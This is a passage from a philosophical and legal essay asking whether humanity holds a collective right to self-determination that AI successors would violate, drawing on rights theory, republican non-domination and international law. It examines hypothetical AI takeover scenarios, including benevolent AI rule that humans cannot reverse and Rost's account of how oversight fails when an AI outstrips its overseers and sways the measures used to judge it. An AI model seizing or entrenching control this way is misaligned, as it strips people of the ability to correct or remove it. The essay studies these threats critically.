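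Wringe writes about duties, and his argument does not transfer easily to rights on the will theory. Members of an unorganised group can take the first steps towards fulfilling the group's duty, but no member can waive the group's right. Such a group might learn to choose, but it can't choose yet. A will theorist should therefore say that humanity has no right of its own today, though it might acquire one by setting up a world parliament. Oddly, AI successors would then infringe a right of humanity if they took over after the parliament first met, but not if they took over before. A will theorist can answer that successors who took over before would still wrong the individuals whom they prevented from organising.

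Wringe's argument is more useful to an interest theorist, who does not require the group to be an agent. Schwenkenbecher argues in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* that individuals in an unstructured group can hold duties jointly, so that the duties belong neither to a group agent nor to each person separately. The collective conception describes rights in the same way. If billions of people can jointly owe something, their lack of organisation does not by itself show that they cannot jointly be owed something. This does not prove that humanity has a right, because rights and duties do not always go together; infants, for example, have rights but no duties.

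### Solidarity and the missing outsider

Some philosophers think that a group can hold rights only if its members feel that they belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this view. Marlies Galenkamp requires strong solidarity, of the kind found in communities that shape their members' identities. Michael McDonald requires members to share an understanding that they have obligations to one another. Humanity does badly on Galenkamp's test, because most people would make sacrifices for their family or country that they would never make for a stranger on another continent. It may do slightly better on McDonald's, since many people believe that all humans owe one another at least basic respect, but plenty of people have never accepted this.

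Solidarity is a doubtful requirement in any case. A country in civil war has very little of it, but a foreign power that annexed the country would still wrong its people. Solidarity may help a group defend its right without being the source of that right.

A more radical objection is that humanity could never be a political group, because it has no outsiders. According to Schmitt, a people exists politically only as long as it decides for itself who its enemies are. Humanity has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", because a human enemy is still human. He thinks a global society without an adversary would be no more of a unit than the tenants of an apartment house or the passengers on a bus.

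Schmitt's reason for saying that humanity has no enemy would not apply to hostile AI successors if they were not part of humanity, which is a further question. But on his account, a threat is not enough to make them an enemy. The group must itself recognise them as one, and a people that lets someone else decide this is no longer politically free. Humanity has no means of making such a decision, and people would probably disagree, since some would welcome the successors and others would have built them. Schmitt holds that people who refuse to recognise their group's enemy may end up on the enemy's side, so the resulting conflict might be largely between humans. If the handover were comfortable, many people might see no enemy at all.

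Schmitt also warns that states use the word "humanity" to deny that their opponents belong to it. A government might bomb a rival's data centres in the name of humanity when it mainly wanted to protect its own AI industry. This is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims to speak for humanity, but such misuse doesn't show that humanity has nothing to defend.

The objection is also mistaken in holding that a collective identity requires an outsider. Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, examines two arguments for this claim. One, from Hegel, is that I can see myself as a self only if someone I recognise as a self also recognises me. The other, from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is that a sense of self develops only through dialogue. Abizadeh objects that applying these arguments to groups commits a compositional fallacy, by assuming that what is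 true of the parts must be true of the whole. Every member of a chess club needs an opponent, but they can play each other without a rival club. Human beings can likewise recognise and talk to one another without anyone outside humanity.

Schmitt's tenants are in a better position than he suggests, because twelve households in the same building can jointly own a garden even if nobody has ever tried to take it from them. Their right requires only that somebody could owe them a duty, and that somebody could be one of the twelve households. If humanity became a right-holder only when AI successors appeared, its right would come too late to forbid anyone from building them.

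### Staying alive and having a say

On the collective conception, humanity can hold a right if people share an interest of the right kind, even if humanity is not an agent, a living organism or a close community. Raz's three conditions help to identify which interests qualify. Raz did not apply them to humanity, so the application here is a reconstruction.

An interest in staying alive is important enough to put others under a duty, so it satisfies the first condition. But it fails the third, because one person's interest in living is sufficient to oblige everyone else not to kill that person. AI successors who killed all eight billion people would violate eight billion individual rights, and each victim would have had the same complaint if the successors had killed nobody else. Staying alive is not a public good either, since successors could spare one person and kill another. Humanity's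 collective right, if it has one, is therefore not simply a right to stay alive.

Survival can still be part of a collective right, as safety was for the pedestrians who needed walkways. One person's interest in surviving would not oblige the world to build a defence against asteroids, but everyone's interests together might. The same could be true of a costly system for detecting dangerous AIs. People would jointly hold a right to the protection, which could cover everybody at once.

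The interest in having a say in the long future is a better candidate. The public good here is that the future remains open to human decision, so that people can still change course together. If the future is open in this way for anyone, it is open for everyone, including people who never vote, and one person's benefit from it leaves no less for the rest. The weight of an individual vote is not a public good, because every additional voter reduces it. People also have the interest in having a say as members of a group, because they want to take part in decisions that they share with others.

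One might doubt that this interest is strong enough to justify a duty. Most people have never noticeably influenced the course of history. A farmer who has no power over her own government may reasonably ask what she would lose if AIs replaced the politicians and executives who now ignore her. Even citizens of democracies, who can vote in their own countries, have no vote on the future of the world.

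The farmer does have something to lose, though. Others can sometimes persuade, replace or outlive the people who now shape the world, and none of those people has settled the future for good. An irreversible handover would remove the chance that she or her grandchildren might one day have more influence. Many people also care about things that will outlast them, such as their families, their languages and the institutions they helped build. This interest is real, but a defender of humanity's right should admit that it is less definite than a citizen's interest in keeping a vote she already has.

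The interest seems to meet Raz's third condition. If one person's interest in an open human future were sufficient by itself, anybody could demand that the rest of the world give up whatever benefits a handover might bring. That is hard to believe, though it is much more plausible that billions of people's interests could together justify such a demand. Whether they do depends on how strong each interest is and what others would have to give up, which Raz's conditions alone cannot settle.

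Preda's objection about individual claims to a fair share has less force here than it had for cycle paths, because nobody can divide control of the future into eight billion portions. But perhaps it can be divided into a few large ones. Some communities might choose to live under AI government while others governed themselves, without either deciding for the other. The collective right is therefore most plausible for decisions that have one outcome for everybody, such as whether to create AIs that no human institution could later restrain, and less plausible for local decisions, such as whether a town should have an AI mayor.

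### The dead, the living and the unborn

About four people are born every second, and about two die. If the holders of the right are the people now alive, as Newman objected, humanity is a new holder several times a second. Jones tolerates such changes if the members' interests are reasonably continuous, but humanity's aims are not. Many people in medieval Europe would have wanted the whole world to become Christian, and many of their descendants would not. But an interest in having a say can survive a complete change in what people want to say. A right based on this interest therefore holds up better when the membership changes than a right to preserve any particular way of life.

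It would be simpler if humanity were a single community that persisted through the generations, but the corporate conception is difficult to apply even to humanity understood this way. People often think of nations like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Poles, whom people regard as one nation even though they spent long periods without political independence. Birth to human parents has so far distinguished humanity's members from outsiders well enough. But Newman also expects a lasting group to have central values, and these are much harder to name because human beings have fought each other over most of the candidates.

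Future people can have claims without belonging to a single persisting entity. Feinberg argues that they have contingent rights against those now alive. If they come to exist, they will have interests that present actions can damage. This holds even though nobody knows who they will be. Someone who sees shadowy human figures in the distance must not throw bombs at them, even without knowing who they are or how many there are. Feinberg was thinking mainly of pollution, but his reasoning also applies to loss of control. If people in 2300 will have an interest in deciding their own future, irreversibly handing control to AI today could wrong them just as poisoning a river could.

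Johnson explains that who is born depends on exactly when parents conceive, and small events affect that timing. A handover to AI would change so much that, after a few generations, entirely different people would exist. Someone born under AI rule in 2300 would owe her existence to the handover, so it cannot have made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. To solve this problem, Johnson argues that the handover affects the human species, which exists now and will later have her as a part, much as a teenager who smokes harms an adult who is a later part of the same life. This solution requires accepting his view of species.

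Part of the problem has a simpler answer. Suppose a slave owner arranged for two slaves to meet, and they had a child. The child would never have existed without slavery, but she has as much right to be free as anyone else. The woman born in 2300 could likewise object to rulers who deny her a say, whatever events led to her birth. Her complaint against the people who handed over control centuries earlier is less secure, because it depends on whether someone can wrong her without making her worse off.

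Extinction is different because it leaves no future people to complain. Feinberg imagines that the whole world converts to an ascetic religion and everyone agrees to have no more children. He calls the resulting extinction a tragedy but is inclined to think it "would violate no one's rights". Future people have rights only if they will exist, and in this case none will. Kulveit's claim that people now alive may not make extinction-level decisions for all potential future humans therefore needs a basis other than future people's rights, unless merely possible people have a right to be born.

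Feinberg's example also depends on unanimity. Suppose half the world gave up having children because they preferred the company of AIs, and the successors then prevented the other half from having any. Those who still wanted children would have an individual complaint, and people who did not want to be parents might still want human beings to exist after them. The people objecting would be alive, so nobody would need to speak for the unborn.

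## Why peoples may govern themselves, and whether humanity may too

Humanity's shared interest in having a say in the future is not enough by itself to support a claim to self-government. Football supporters share an interest in who runs their club, but nobody thinks this entitles them to found a state. The argument's third premise is that the reasons peoples may govern themselves also apply to humanity. Philosophers disagree about what those reasons are.

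Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, point out that the right to self-determination concerns who should decide, and leaves open which decision is best. If a people has the right, its decision binds others even when it is mistaken. To see how the two questions differ, suppose AIs govern every human being, and are wiser and kinder than any human government has ever been. Nobody goes hungry, the courts are fair, and people may criticise their rulers as much as they like. But the AIs could change these terms at any time, and no human institution could stop them.

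### Encompassing groups

Margalit and Raz ask which features of a group would make self-government good for its members, rather than starting from a definition of a nation. They compare peoples with groups that clearly have no right to self-government, such as Tottenham supporters and novel readers. They find six relevant features and call a group that has all six an encompassing group. They did not have humanity in mind, so the verdicts on humanity below are a reconstruction.

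| Feature of an encompassing group | Does humanity have it? |
|---|---|
| A common culture covers many important parts of life | No. All societies have language, music and families, but not the same ones |
| People who grow up in the group take on its culture, which shapes their tastes and opportunities | Only through the culture of some smaller group |
| Membership depends partly on recognition by other members | No. A person whom others refuse to recognise as human is human all the same |
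| Membership is important to how people see themselves and each other | Weakly |
| Membership is a matter of belonging, not achievement | Yes |
| The group is too large for its members all to know one another | Yes |

Of the features that Margalit and Raz think qualify a group for self-government, the one humanity has most clearly is that membership depends on belonging rather than achievement. Being a good Irishman is an achievement, they write, but being an Irishman is not, and the same is true of being human. They think such an identity is especially secure because nobody can lose it by failing at something. That security would matter more than it does now if AIs outdid people at everything they take pride in.

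The lack of a shared culture is a more serious problem, because the argument for self-government depends on having one. According to Margalit and Raz, people live well by succeeding in worthwhile activities and relationships, which their culture supplies. For example, nobody can be a godparent or a goalkeeper in a culture without that role. When a culture decays or suffers persecution, its members have fewer good lives to choose from. Their self-respect also depends partly on whether others respect the groups they identify with. Self-government is a means of protecting both these choices and people's self-respect, and a group sometimes needs it because outsiders would persecute, neglect or misunderstand the group.

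A Neapolitan gets these options from Naples and Italy, and humanity adds no others. But the argument still has some force for humanity as a whole, because AI rule would leave every human culture vulnerable to the same outsiders. People's sense of a shared human identity is weak, but it could grow. If AIs became everyone's colleagues and neighbours, being human might be one of the first things people noticed about each other. Which traits people notice depends on the society they live in. Reading the latest novel, for example, marks a person as one of the intelligentsia in some countries but goes unnoticed in others.

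By this standard the benevolent AIs look nearly blameless, since they could look after languages and festivals better than most governments do. Margalit and Raz let peoples judge for themselves whether they need independence, because members usually know best. But they add that an impartial tribunal would be "a far superior solution" if the world had one with reliable powers of enforcement, and wise AIs might be able to serve as that tribunal.

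One remaining complaint is that people might find it humiliating to be the wards of machines. Margalit and Raz take such feelings seriously even when they are unjustified, because a person who feels despised is worse off for it. But these people's grandchildren might not feel humiliated. The other complaint is stronger. Margalit and Raz also hold that every adult should have the option of taking part in politics, even though most people may reasonably decline it. This option doesn't require a state of one's own, since members of a minority can be politically active in a country they share with others. But under the AIs, nobody anywhere could take part in politics that decided anything, so the option would no longer exist.

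### Makers and takers

Stilz (2015) argues in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* that citizens are both "takers", who benefit from their institutions or suffer under them, and "makers", who have an interest in deciding together how to order their common life. An account that looks only at how well a government treats people leaves out their interest as makers. Because of that interest, even a just foreign government can wrong the people it rules.

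Giving everyone a vote is not enough to satisfy this interest. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, annexed Libya and given every Libyan the full rights of a French citizen. A referendum across France and Libya might have approved the annexation, carried almost entirely by French votes. Libyans would have had equal votes as individuals but no say as a group in whether to join France. A peaceful takeover in which digital minds gain the vote and come to outnumber humans has the same structure.

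On Stilz's view, a state is something its citizens do together. They pay taxes, obey laws and cooperate with judges, and they expect their fellow citizens to do the same. The state is therefore partly their own creation. If Argentina annexed Brazil and Argentine law was equally good, a tourist in Brazil would have no reason to mind, but a Brazilian who values what Brazilians have built together would mind very much.

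Stilz sets three conditions for having this interest in self-determination. The group must already cooperate politically, its cooperation must be able to support institutions that protect basic rights, and most of its members must freely affirm that cooperation. Humanity does not meet the first condition today, because humans as a whole do not sustain any political institution. A defender also cannot say that humanity has always been a people, because on this account a group cannot be a people before it cooperates politically.

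However, the account does not require a fully formed state. A separatist party or a national liberation movement can supply the necessary cooperation if it represents a broad range of people in the territory it claims. A worldwide movement to keep AI under human control might therefore bring humanity closer to being a people than anything humans share by nature. For now, the interest applies more clearly to institutions that separate groups of humans have made. If AIs replaced every government at once, Brazilians and Kenyans would each lose institutions they had made, but humanity would not lose any that it had made as a whole.

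David Miller, a political philosopher, objects that theories in this Kantian family cannot plausibly explain the "self" in self-determination without tacitly relying on the political identities they claim to do without. If he is right, humanity would need a common political identity before it could be self-determining, and most people think of themselves politically as citizens of a country. *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality* (Maguire 2024) relies openly on national identity. On this view, the relationship between co-nationals is valuable in itself and gives them a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs. The fact that most humans will never meet does not rule out such a relationship among them, since most Brazilians will never meet each other either. A more important difference is that humanity so far has few collective affairs compared with Brazilians.

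Where people do have institutions of their own, Stilz thinks they can object to benevolent rule however good its results. She writes that she would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's choice of a new colleague, even in favour of the candidate she had wanted. People could make the same objection to AIs that always chose what humans would have chosen. The AIs could not reply that people would agree to the arrangement if they understood it better. *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021), a critique of her later book *Territorial Sovereignty*, reads her as requiring people's actual, not merely hypothetical, consent, though it argues that she applies this requirement inconsistently.

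If humans came to like being governed by AIs, it would be harder to say what was wrong with it. Stilz accepts that people can come to affirm a union that began by force. In Hawaii, where plantation owners had overthrown the queen in 1893, 93 per cent eventually voted to become an American state. Stilz doesn't require full democracy either, as long as people's approval is free of fear and manipulation. That would be hard to check if the rulers understood human psychology much better than humans did. Even if the approval was genuine, humans might not have made the government. On her account, a human state belongs to its citizens because it needs their willing cooperation. A government that could run the courts, the farms and the police without human help wouldn't need that cooperation, so people could be glad of it without having had any part in it.

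### Living at another's pleasure

Some philosophers would condemn the AIs in the example simply because they could change their terms whenever they liked. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. A benevolent despot might protect people so well that nobody had to fear a neighbour or an employer, but those people would still depend on the despot's good will, because nothing would force the despot to keep treating them well.

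Pettit proposes a test for whether a government dominates its citizens. Suppose it decides to build a prison near someone's home. If citizens share control of the government on equal terms, the resident can regard the decision as tough luck. Under the benevolent AIs, the resident can't be sure it was, because only the AIs' good character guarantees that they chose the site fairly. This objection holds even if the AIs never make a mistake and everyone likes them.

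It is less clear that the wrong is done to humanity. Pettit uses "people" for the individuals whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to act, so without a state there is no people. He also sees nothing bad in the domination of a group as such. If a foreign power or a multinational corporation dominates a people's government, this matters because individual citizens are then subject to a power they do not control. By the same reasoning, benevolent AIs would wrong each human they ruled. Still, these individuals would become free by gaining control over whoever governs them, and they could only have that control together. One can construct a collective right from this, held jointly by everyone under the AIs' power, though Pettit does not do so.

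*The Domination of States* (2016) challenges Pettit's view that only representative states can claim freedom from outside domination. If that challenge succeeds, humanity's lack of representative institutions need not rule out a similar claim. But humanity cannot make decisions as a group, which even an unrepresentative state can do. In *Group Agency, Interference and Domination*, Litalien (2020) argues that groups need protection from domination when they are agents, because dominating the group damages its members' agency. Litalien's examples are Indigenous peoples in Canada, who have organisations and shared goals. This argument would cover many groups within humanity, but not yet humanity as a whole.

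Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, also starts from indigenous peoples, most of whom live scattered among others and do not want a separate state. She rejects the usual idea that a group governs itself when it controls a sphere in which outsiders may not interfere. A powerful neighbour can dominate a weaker one without interfering, by setting the conditions under which the weaker one must act. Young suggests that the United States dominates Mexico in this way. Humans could similarly lose control to AIs that held no office and left every parliament alone, if those AIs owned so many of the ports, farms and power stations that parliaments had little left to decide.

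Young argues that groups that affect one another need common institutions rather than separation, so that they can negotiate as equals, and that weaker groups need material support to negotiate effectively. This makes her account easier to apply to humans and AIs, who would probably share the same cities and markets. But if humans and AIs governed together, and humans could really contest and change the terms, nobody would be dominating humans, even though they would not have sole control of the future. Non-domination therefore supports a right not to live under AI rulers, but not a right to steer the future alone.

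### A right that divides humanity

Self-determination has always settled which humans may decide for which others. Under it, Kenyans rather than the British should govern Kenya. It seems to settle nothing when applied to all humans at once, because no other humans remain to be kept out. The theories also assume a divided world. Margalit and Raz assume a world of states and nations, and call it pointless to speculate about a world with a fundamentally different social basis. Pettit assumes that states will continue to exist. *Territorial Sovereignty* even argues that the interest in self-determination counts against a world state, because people need a variety of states to live under institutions that reflect their own convictions.

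The objection matters in practice because, if humanity as a whole had authority over its future, a world majority might overrule Kenyans on decisions about Kenya. A right proposed as a defence against AI rule would then threaten the self-government that peoples already have.

But the twelve households can keep a developer out of their garden without deciding how anyone decorates a flat. Humanity's right could likewise exclude outside rule while leaving most decisions to individual peoples. Humanity can have this right even though no outsider has been able to govern the earth until now, just as the households have a right to their garden even if no one has ever tried to take it.

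Humanity even has one advantage over ordinary peoples, because a claim on behalf of all humans does not have to justify a border that leaves some humans out. Voting cannot settle where one people ends and another begins, since somebody must first decide who may vote. Margalit and Raz mock the principle that every part of a larger whole may veto its own membership in that whole. The principle does not say which groups count as parts, so everyone whose surname starts with "g" and ends with "e" might count as one. A claim on behalf of all humans does still have to explain why the border should leave out AIs.

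Humanity may need a right of its own even though the existing rights of peoples would already forbid AIs from ruling everyone, since such rule would deprive each people of self-government. Peoples cannot protect these rights separately. If one country built AIs that no one could restrain, every other country might lose its independence as well. Young prescribes common institutions for this kind of interdependence, and the most defensible version of humanity's right may be a federal one, in which the world's peoples jointly hold a right to regulate whatever could end self-government for them all. This version is a reconstruction. It would give little to the billions of people who live under governments they do not control if they held the right only through those governments.

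### Rule by the more competent

The democratic theorist Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians partly because no human group had ever shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge. That would support the successionists' answer that no empire was ever as wise as the AIs they have in mind.

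One reply is that knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to command. The philosopher David Estlund calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A dentist may know what a patient should eat without having the right to control the patient's diet. But competence sometimes helps justify authority. Parents may decide for small children partly because they know more, so a defender of self-government has to explain why very wise AIs would not have similar authority over humans.

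Stilz offers a way of doing so. She accepts that outsiders may rule a people that cannot yet sustain institutions protecting basic rights, if they aim to return power as quickly as possible. The ruler must not judge whether the people is capable, and ideally an impartial international body would. The condition is a minimum standard, so a people that can protect basic rights keeps its claim even if somebody else would protect them ten times better, just as competent adults need not obey a cleverer neighbour. Humans might fall below the standard if, for example, they could not stop anyone with a laboratory from releasing deadly viruses. Even then, the argument would justify only temporary rule, and the AIs could not appoint themselves.

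How much competence matters also depends on the kind of decision. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and need not care whether a doctor or a machine produces it. A prisoner sentenced by a machine loses something even if the sentence is fair, because the judge is not a fellow citizen who can answer for it. Tasioulas thinks that taking part in government similarly affirms people's status as free and equal. He also cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. This may reflect their opinion of politicians more than a willingness to accept rulers whom nobody could remove, but it suggests that many people value participation less than philosophers do.

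Rost thinks the most promising defence of AI authority comes from Raz's "service conception", which holds that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost doubts that humans could judge the record of an AI far beyond them. Its decisions would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would otherwise have gone, and it could influence the measures people used to assess it. People would also need to know whether those measures captured what mattered, and perhaps only the AI could tell them. This is a strong reason not to trust such a ruler, but it does not show that the ruler would govern badly.

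Rost claims more broadly that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Central bankers know more about money than legislators, but legislators have their own economists, can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the bank's leaders. These checks work independently, so a legislature may still be able to hold a secretive bank to account. If an AI far surpassed everyone who oversaw it, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the AI does.

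To test this, Rost imagines a modest arrangement in which an AI faithfully tries to do its job within a limited remit, human institutions can override or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost finds that the arrangement still fails four of six standards for structural reasons. Better design might fix two of the failures, which are that everything depends on a single system and that the AI's remit would tend to grow, because legislatures that saw it do well would have good reason to keep giving it new areas. The other two are that people could not follow the AI's reasons and could not in practice stop it.

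One objection is that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail standards taken from democratic and republican theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while software that advises judges on sentencing does poorly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can be met, but it doesn't give someone who thinks that only results matter a reason to adopt them.

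Rost's analysis also raises a problem for defenders of self-government. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the dominating institution by limiting its powers or replacing its officials. If the source of domination is the gap in ability itself, such reforms can't remove it. Rost suggests that several AIs might check one another. That could help, but humans could lose this protection if the AIs began to cooperate, just as a small country that stays independent only because two empires are rivals could lose its independence if they came to terms. Unless someone finds a way for humans to control AIs much more capable than themselves, the argument from non-domination would count against creating such AIs at all, not just against putting them in charge.

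## Peoples and humankind in international law

A law can bind a government even if moral arguments for self-government don't persuade it. International law gives peoples a right to self-determination. It also gives a few rights to humankind, which in legal texts usually means the human community across past, present and future generations.

These rights differ in legal force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Customary law consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them, and it can bind states that have not signed a treaty. Most UN General Assembly declarations are soft law, meaning that states have agreed on a text without binding themselves to obey it. A proposal by scholars or a single government has no legal force unless states adopt it.

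Soft law can lead to binding law over time. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a non-binding resolution on 10 December 1948 (Spijkers, 2011, *The United Nations and the Evolution of Global Values*). The declaration later inspired binding treaties and changes in many countries' own laws. Self-determination became law in a similar way.

### From principle to binding right

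The UN Charter, a binding treaty of 1945, lists respect for the "self-determination of peoples" among the foundations of friendly relations between nations. It describes self-determination as a principle and does not expressly give any people a right to it. Several founding members of the UN had colonies, and the Charter required them to develop self-government there according to the peoples' "stages of advancement". A colonial power could therefore accept the principle while claiming that its subjects were not ready to govern themselves.

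The Universal Declaration did not mention self-determination. In *The Evolving Understanding of Rights*, a commission led by the former British prime minister Gordon Brown finds the omission understandable, because most colonies gained independence after 1948. But it notes that the declaration used the language of colonialism, referring to the peoples of territories under member states' jurisdiction.

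By 1960, when seventeen African countries became independent, the balance of votes at the UN had changed. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), usually called resolution 1514, proclaimed that all peoples have the right to self-determination and may "freely determine their political status". Eighty-nine states voted for it and none against, though Britain, France, the United States and six others abstained. Its third paragraph rejects the colonial powers' usual argument, stating that a people's supposed unreadiness of any kind should never serve as a "pretext for delaying independence".

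This rule matters for the argument that AIs should govern because they would do it better. Under resolution 1514, a people does not have to show that it would govern itself well, let alone better than its present rulers. However, the rule forbids only pretexts, and a short delay might sometimes have a genuine reason. The UN itself governed East Timor from 1999 to 2002, after militias and departing Indonesian forces had destroyed much of the country, and then handed power to elected Timorese leaders. Stilz's allowance for temporary outside rule fits this episode well, but it would not cover rulers who meant to stay.

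Self-determination became binding treaty law through two human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Article 1, which is the same in both, repeats the wording of resolution 1514, forbids depriving a people of its means of subsistence, and obliges the states that join to respect the right and promote its realisation. The covenants entered into force in 1976, and each now has more than 170 parties.

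Most of the other rights in the covenants belong to individuals, and this difference affects who can bring a complaint. Bernard Ominayak, chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in Alberta, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the province had leased the band's land for oil and gas exploration. In 1990 the committee replied that no individual can claim to be the victim of a breach of Article 1, because that article gives rights to peoples. It considered the complaint under an article that protects members of minorities, which it found Canada had violated. The law therefore recognises a right of the group that is more than the individual rights of its members, but in this case Ominayak could rely only on the individual rights.

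Under the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, resolution 2625, a people may choose independence, free association with another state, integration into another state, or any other status it freely determines. States must not use force to deprive peoples of this choice. Self-determination does not, however, authorise anyone to break up a state whose government represents the whole people of its territory without distinction of race, creed or colour. The resolution is soft law in form, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has treated parts of it as evidence of customary international law.

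A people may choose not to be independent, but soft law attaches conditions to that choice. Under UN General Assembly resolution 1541 of 1960, a territory in free association must remain free to change its status later. The Cook Islands, for example, have governed themselves in association with New Zealand since 1965 and could still leave. Integration may be permanent, but the people who join must become equal citizens and take an effective part in government at every level. A reversible handover to AI would resemble free association, but an irreversible one in which humans no longer took part in government would meet neither set of conditions, even if everyone had agreed to it.

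### Four cases at the International Court of Justice

The court's judgments bind only the states in the dispute, and its advisory opinions are not binding. States and other courts still treat both as authoritative accounts of the law.

In December 1974 the General Assembly asked the court about Western Sahara, a Spanish colony that Morocco and Mauritania both claimed because of historic ties. In its opinion of October 1975, the court found that some of the territory's tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco, but it found no tie of sovereignty that could override the inhabitants' right to decide their future by freely expressing their will. The court also acknowledged that the General Assembly had sometimes not consulted a population because it did not consider it a people, so someone may have to decide whether a population is a people before it can vote. Within weeks of the opinion,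 Morocco sent about 350,000 civilians across the border, and over the following years it took control of most of the territory.

Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and later made a treaty with Australia to share the oil and gas under the nearby sea. In the East Timor case, Portugal sued Australia over the treaty at the International Court of Justice. In 1995 the court agreed with Portugal that self-determination is a right *erga omnes*, which means that every state owes the international community as a whole a duty to respect it. But the court declined to decide the case, leaving the Timorese with no court that could enforce the right. A ruling against Australia would have required a ruling on Indonesia's conduct, and Indonesia had not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

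Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and later removed all the islanders to make way for an American military base. Mauritian ministers had agreed to the separation, but the International Court of Justice held in its 2019 Chagos opinion that their agreement did not express the free and genuine will of the people, since Mauritius was still under British authority. The court also found that self-determination was already customary law when the islands were separated, and that Britain had to end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. If governments that already depended on AIs for their security and income approved a handover to AI successors, their approval would be open to the same doubt.

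The case also shows how a large group's right can override a smaller group's claim, as humanity's right might. The court treated the right to self-determination as belonging to the people of Mauritius as a whole. It gave no separate right to decide to the Chagossians, some of whom do not want Mauritius to govern the islands.

In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, an opinion Israel rejected. The court described self-determination in cases of foreign occupation as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot override by treaty. An occupying power cannot make the right's existence conditional. The court also held that self-determination protects a people against acts aimed at dispersing it and undermining its integrity as a people. The right therefore protects a people's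 continued existence to some degree, as well as its power to decide.

### Which groups are peoples, and who owes them duties

None of these treaties, resolutions or rulings defines a people. In *The Evolving Understanding of Rights*, Brown's commission accepts that the definition remains controversial and thinks disputes about it should be worked out as human rights issues. In 1989, a group of experts convened by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, suggested describing a people as a group that shares some features, such as a history, language, culture, territory or economic life, and has the will or awareness to be a people. They added that it must be more than an association of individuals within a state. Humanity has a territory and, loosely speaking, a history, but the experts were plainly describing parts of humanity, as courts and governments always have when using the term.

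The best-known discussion of what the right allows is the Supreme Court of Canada's 1998 opinion on whether Quebec could secede unilaterally. The court distinguished internal self-determination, in which a people pursues its political, economic, social and cultural development within an existing state, from external self-determination, which usually means independence. Internal self-determination normally satisfies the right. A people has a right to the external kind if it is a colony or under foreign subjugation, and perhaps also if its own state denies it any meaningful say. The court did not need to decide whether the Québécois are a people, because they clearly had a say in Canada, where a Quebecer had been prime minister for nearly forty of the previous fifty years.

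The distinction can extend to humans and AIs, although the Canadian judges were not considering AI. If AIs ruled without human participation, humans would be in the position of a colonized people. If humans and AIs shared institutions and humans regularly held high office, humans would be closer to the position of the Québécois and, under this reasoning, would have no right to a separate government. The law of peoples therefore supports a right to take part in governing more strongly than a right to govern alone.

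States owe the duties that correspond to a people's right to self-determination. Because these duties are *erga omnes*, they bind every state, not just the one that controls the territory. International law places few direct duties on companies, so if an AI developer ended a people's self-government, the people's legal claim would mainly be against the states that allowed or helped the developer to do it.

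AIs have no duties under present law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) notes that AI agents are not legal persons, although they can do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a human did them. Kolt calls them subjects of law in practice, because their conduct will either comply with the law or break it. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could make AIs legal persons, but that none has to and none should at present. One reason is that a company could shift the blame for harm onto an AI that owned nothing and could not pay. Similarly, if AI successors were given the legal duty to respect humanity's self-determination, the people who built them might claim that the duty was no longer theirs.

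### Mankind's rights in the seabed

One binding treaty, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, makes humanity as a whole a holder of rights. Under Article 137(2), all rights in the resources of the deep seabed belong to "mankind as a whole". These resources are minerals on and beneath the ocean floor outside any country's jurisdiction, and no state may claim them. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the states that have joined the convention, acts on mankind's behalf and decides who may explore or mine there.

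The Authority can probably also go to court for mankind. The convention does not expressly allow it to claim compensation for damage to the seabed, but in a 2011 advisory opinion the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea inferred this right from the Authority's power to act on mankind's behalf (Le Bris, 2017, *Legal implications of the Draft Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mankind*). Any state that has joined the convention may also be able to claim, because the duty to protect the environment of the high seas is owed *erga omnes*.

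The same opinion dealt with private companies, which may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors them. The tribunal held that the sponsoring state must take reasonable care to make the company obey the rules. Governments could treat AI developers in the same way, although no treaty requires them to. The state where a developer trained its models would then owe humankind a duty to supervise the developer.

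Article 137(2) is good evidence that the law can make sense of a right held by humanity as a whole. It is much weaker evidence that humanity has a right to govern itself, because the right it grants is closer to a property right. A family may jointly own a field without having any right to run the village. The arrangement also depends on states' cooperation. The United States has never joined the convention, and in April 2025 its president ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law.

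### The draft declaration of 2015

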